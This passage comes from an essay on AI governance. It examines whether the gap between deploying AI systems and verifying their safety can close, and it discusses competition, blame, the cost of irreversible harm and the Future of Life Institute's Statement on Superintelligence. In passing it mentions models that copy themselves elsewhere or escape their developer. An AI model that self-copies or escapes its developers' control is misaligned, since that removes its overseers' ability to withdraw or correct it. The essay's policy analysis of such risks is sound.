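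He offers two comparisons. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week. Productivity has since increased eightfold, but people still work about twice those hours. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides went within two years from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands, while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its evidence counts against its argument. Dasdan cites research showing that annual working hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, and other research that credits labour regulation for much of Europe's shorter hours. He says the decline has stalled since the 1970s, but competition didn't prevent it before then. He also wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses had not happened, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in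 2026, though only for weeks.

His conditions can also change. If all five are necessary, removing any one would free the competitors. Inspectors who could reliably find large training runs would make enforcement easier, and liability could make defecting less profitable. The argument supports a pessimistic forecast about governments and companies, but not the claim that the gap can't close.

For some decisions, only the forecast matters. A hospital that has to choose a system this year must do so without the evidence, regardless of whether that evidence is impossible to get or merely unavailable. An insurer would charge the same premium in both cases.

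Whether a gap could have been closed affects who is to blame for it. If it is open because companies hurried and governments let them, they are responsible, but nobody is at fault if closing it was impossible. Amodei uses a similar idea to reject the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The objection is fair, because a risk can depend on people's choices and still be large whatever they choose.

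Responsibility is also hard to divide. When evaluators need 11 more months and each developer has a lead of only 4 months, no company can close the gap by waiting alone, and each can truthfully say that its own restraint would not have been enough. A company can still give evaluators access, report its incidents, and support a law that would bind both it and its rivals. It remains responsible for those choices, and a government that could have proposed an agreement is responsible for not doing so. A company that lobbies against a binding rule has a much weaker excuse when it later blames competition.

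Even a gap that closes quickly can have lasting effects. If evaluators finish 11 months after deployment, and each of those months carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the total chance is about 10%. At 5% a month it is 43%. Researchers might later prove exactly what was wrong with the system, which would close the gap in knowledge, but too late to prevent the disaster.

Most deployments today are not irreversible in this way. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded or that has copied itself elsewhere. Dependence could make even a model on the company's own computers hard to withdraw. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan in *AI 2040* aims to keep the whole process reversible, but only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Switching the systems off in such an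 economy would be possible but extremely painful.

The gap is best described as contingent, because nobody has shown that adequate evidence is impossible to obtain. The pessimists may still be right that nobody will obtain it in time. Gaps are much more urgent when the harm could be irreversible, so better tests are needed sooner for a system able to escape its developer than for an unverified hiring tool.

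### What the Statement on Superintelligence would wait for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. This well-known proposal calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. The ban would therefore have no fixed length and would last at least as long as it takes to verify safety.

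An effective ban would have to stop the competition, and that would remove the reason for calling the gap permanent. The view that competition makes the gap permanent therefore implies that governments won't adopt the ban or that somebody will break it, not that the ban will last forever.

If research can close the gap, the ban can be temporary, but only if people do that research. The Statement does not assign the work to anyone. A ban could also reduce the money for it, since companies now pay for much safety research out of what they earn or hope to earn from better models. Governments would then have to pay, as the United States did for seismology. Without that funding, the gap could stay open and a ban meant to be temporary could become permanent.

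The researchers would also need models similar enough to superintelligence to learn from. If weaker models are a poor guide to it, as Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were to today's, a consensus may not form before someone builds superintelligence. *AI 2040* tries to avoid this by allowing systems as good as the best human experts, but no better, while those systems help with the research. The Statement would permit that too, if everyone could agree where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins.

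The danger of irreversible harm is the strongest reason to require the evidence first. It is also a reason to set a demanding standard, because a consensus can be mistaken. If the standard were certainty, the ban would never end, so scientists would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk, and that could take longer than the research. In the 1980s, well after monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, seismologists and weapons scientists were still arguing about whether a complete test ban was verifiable.
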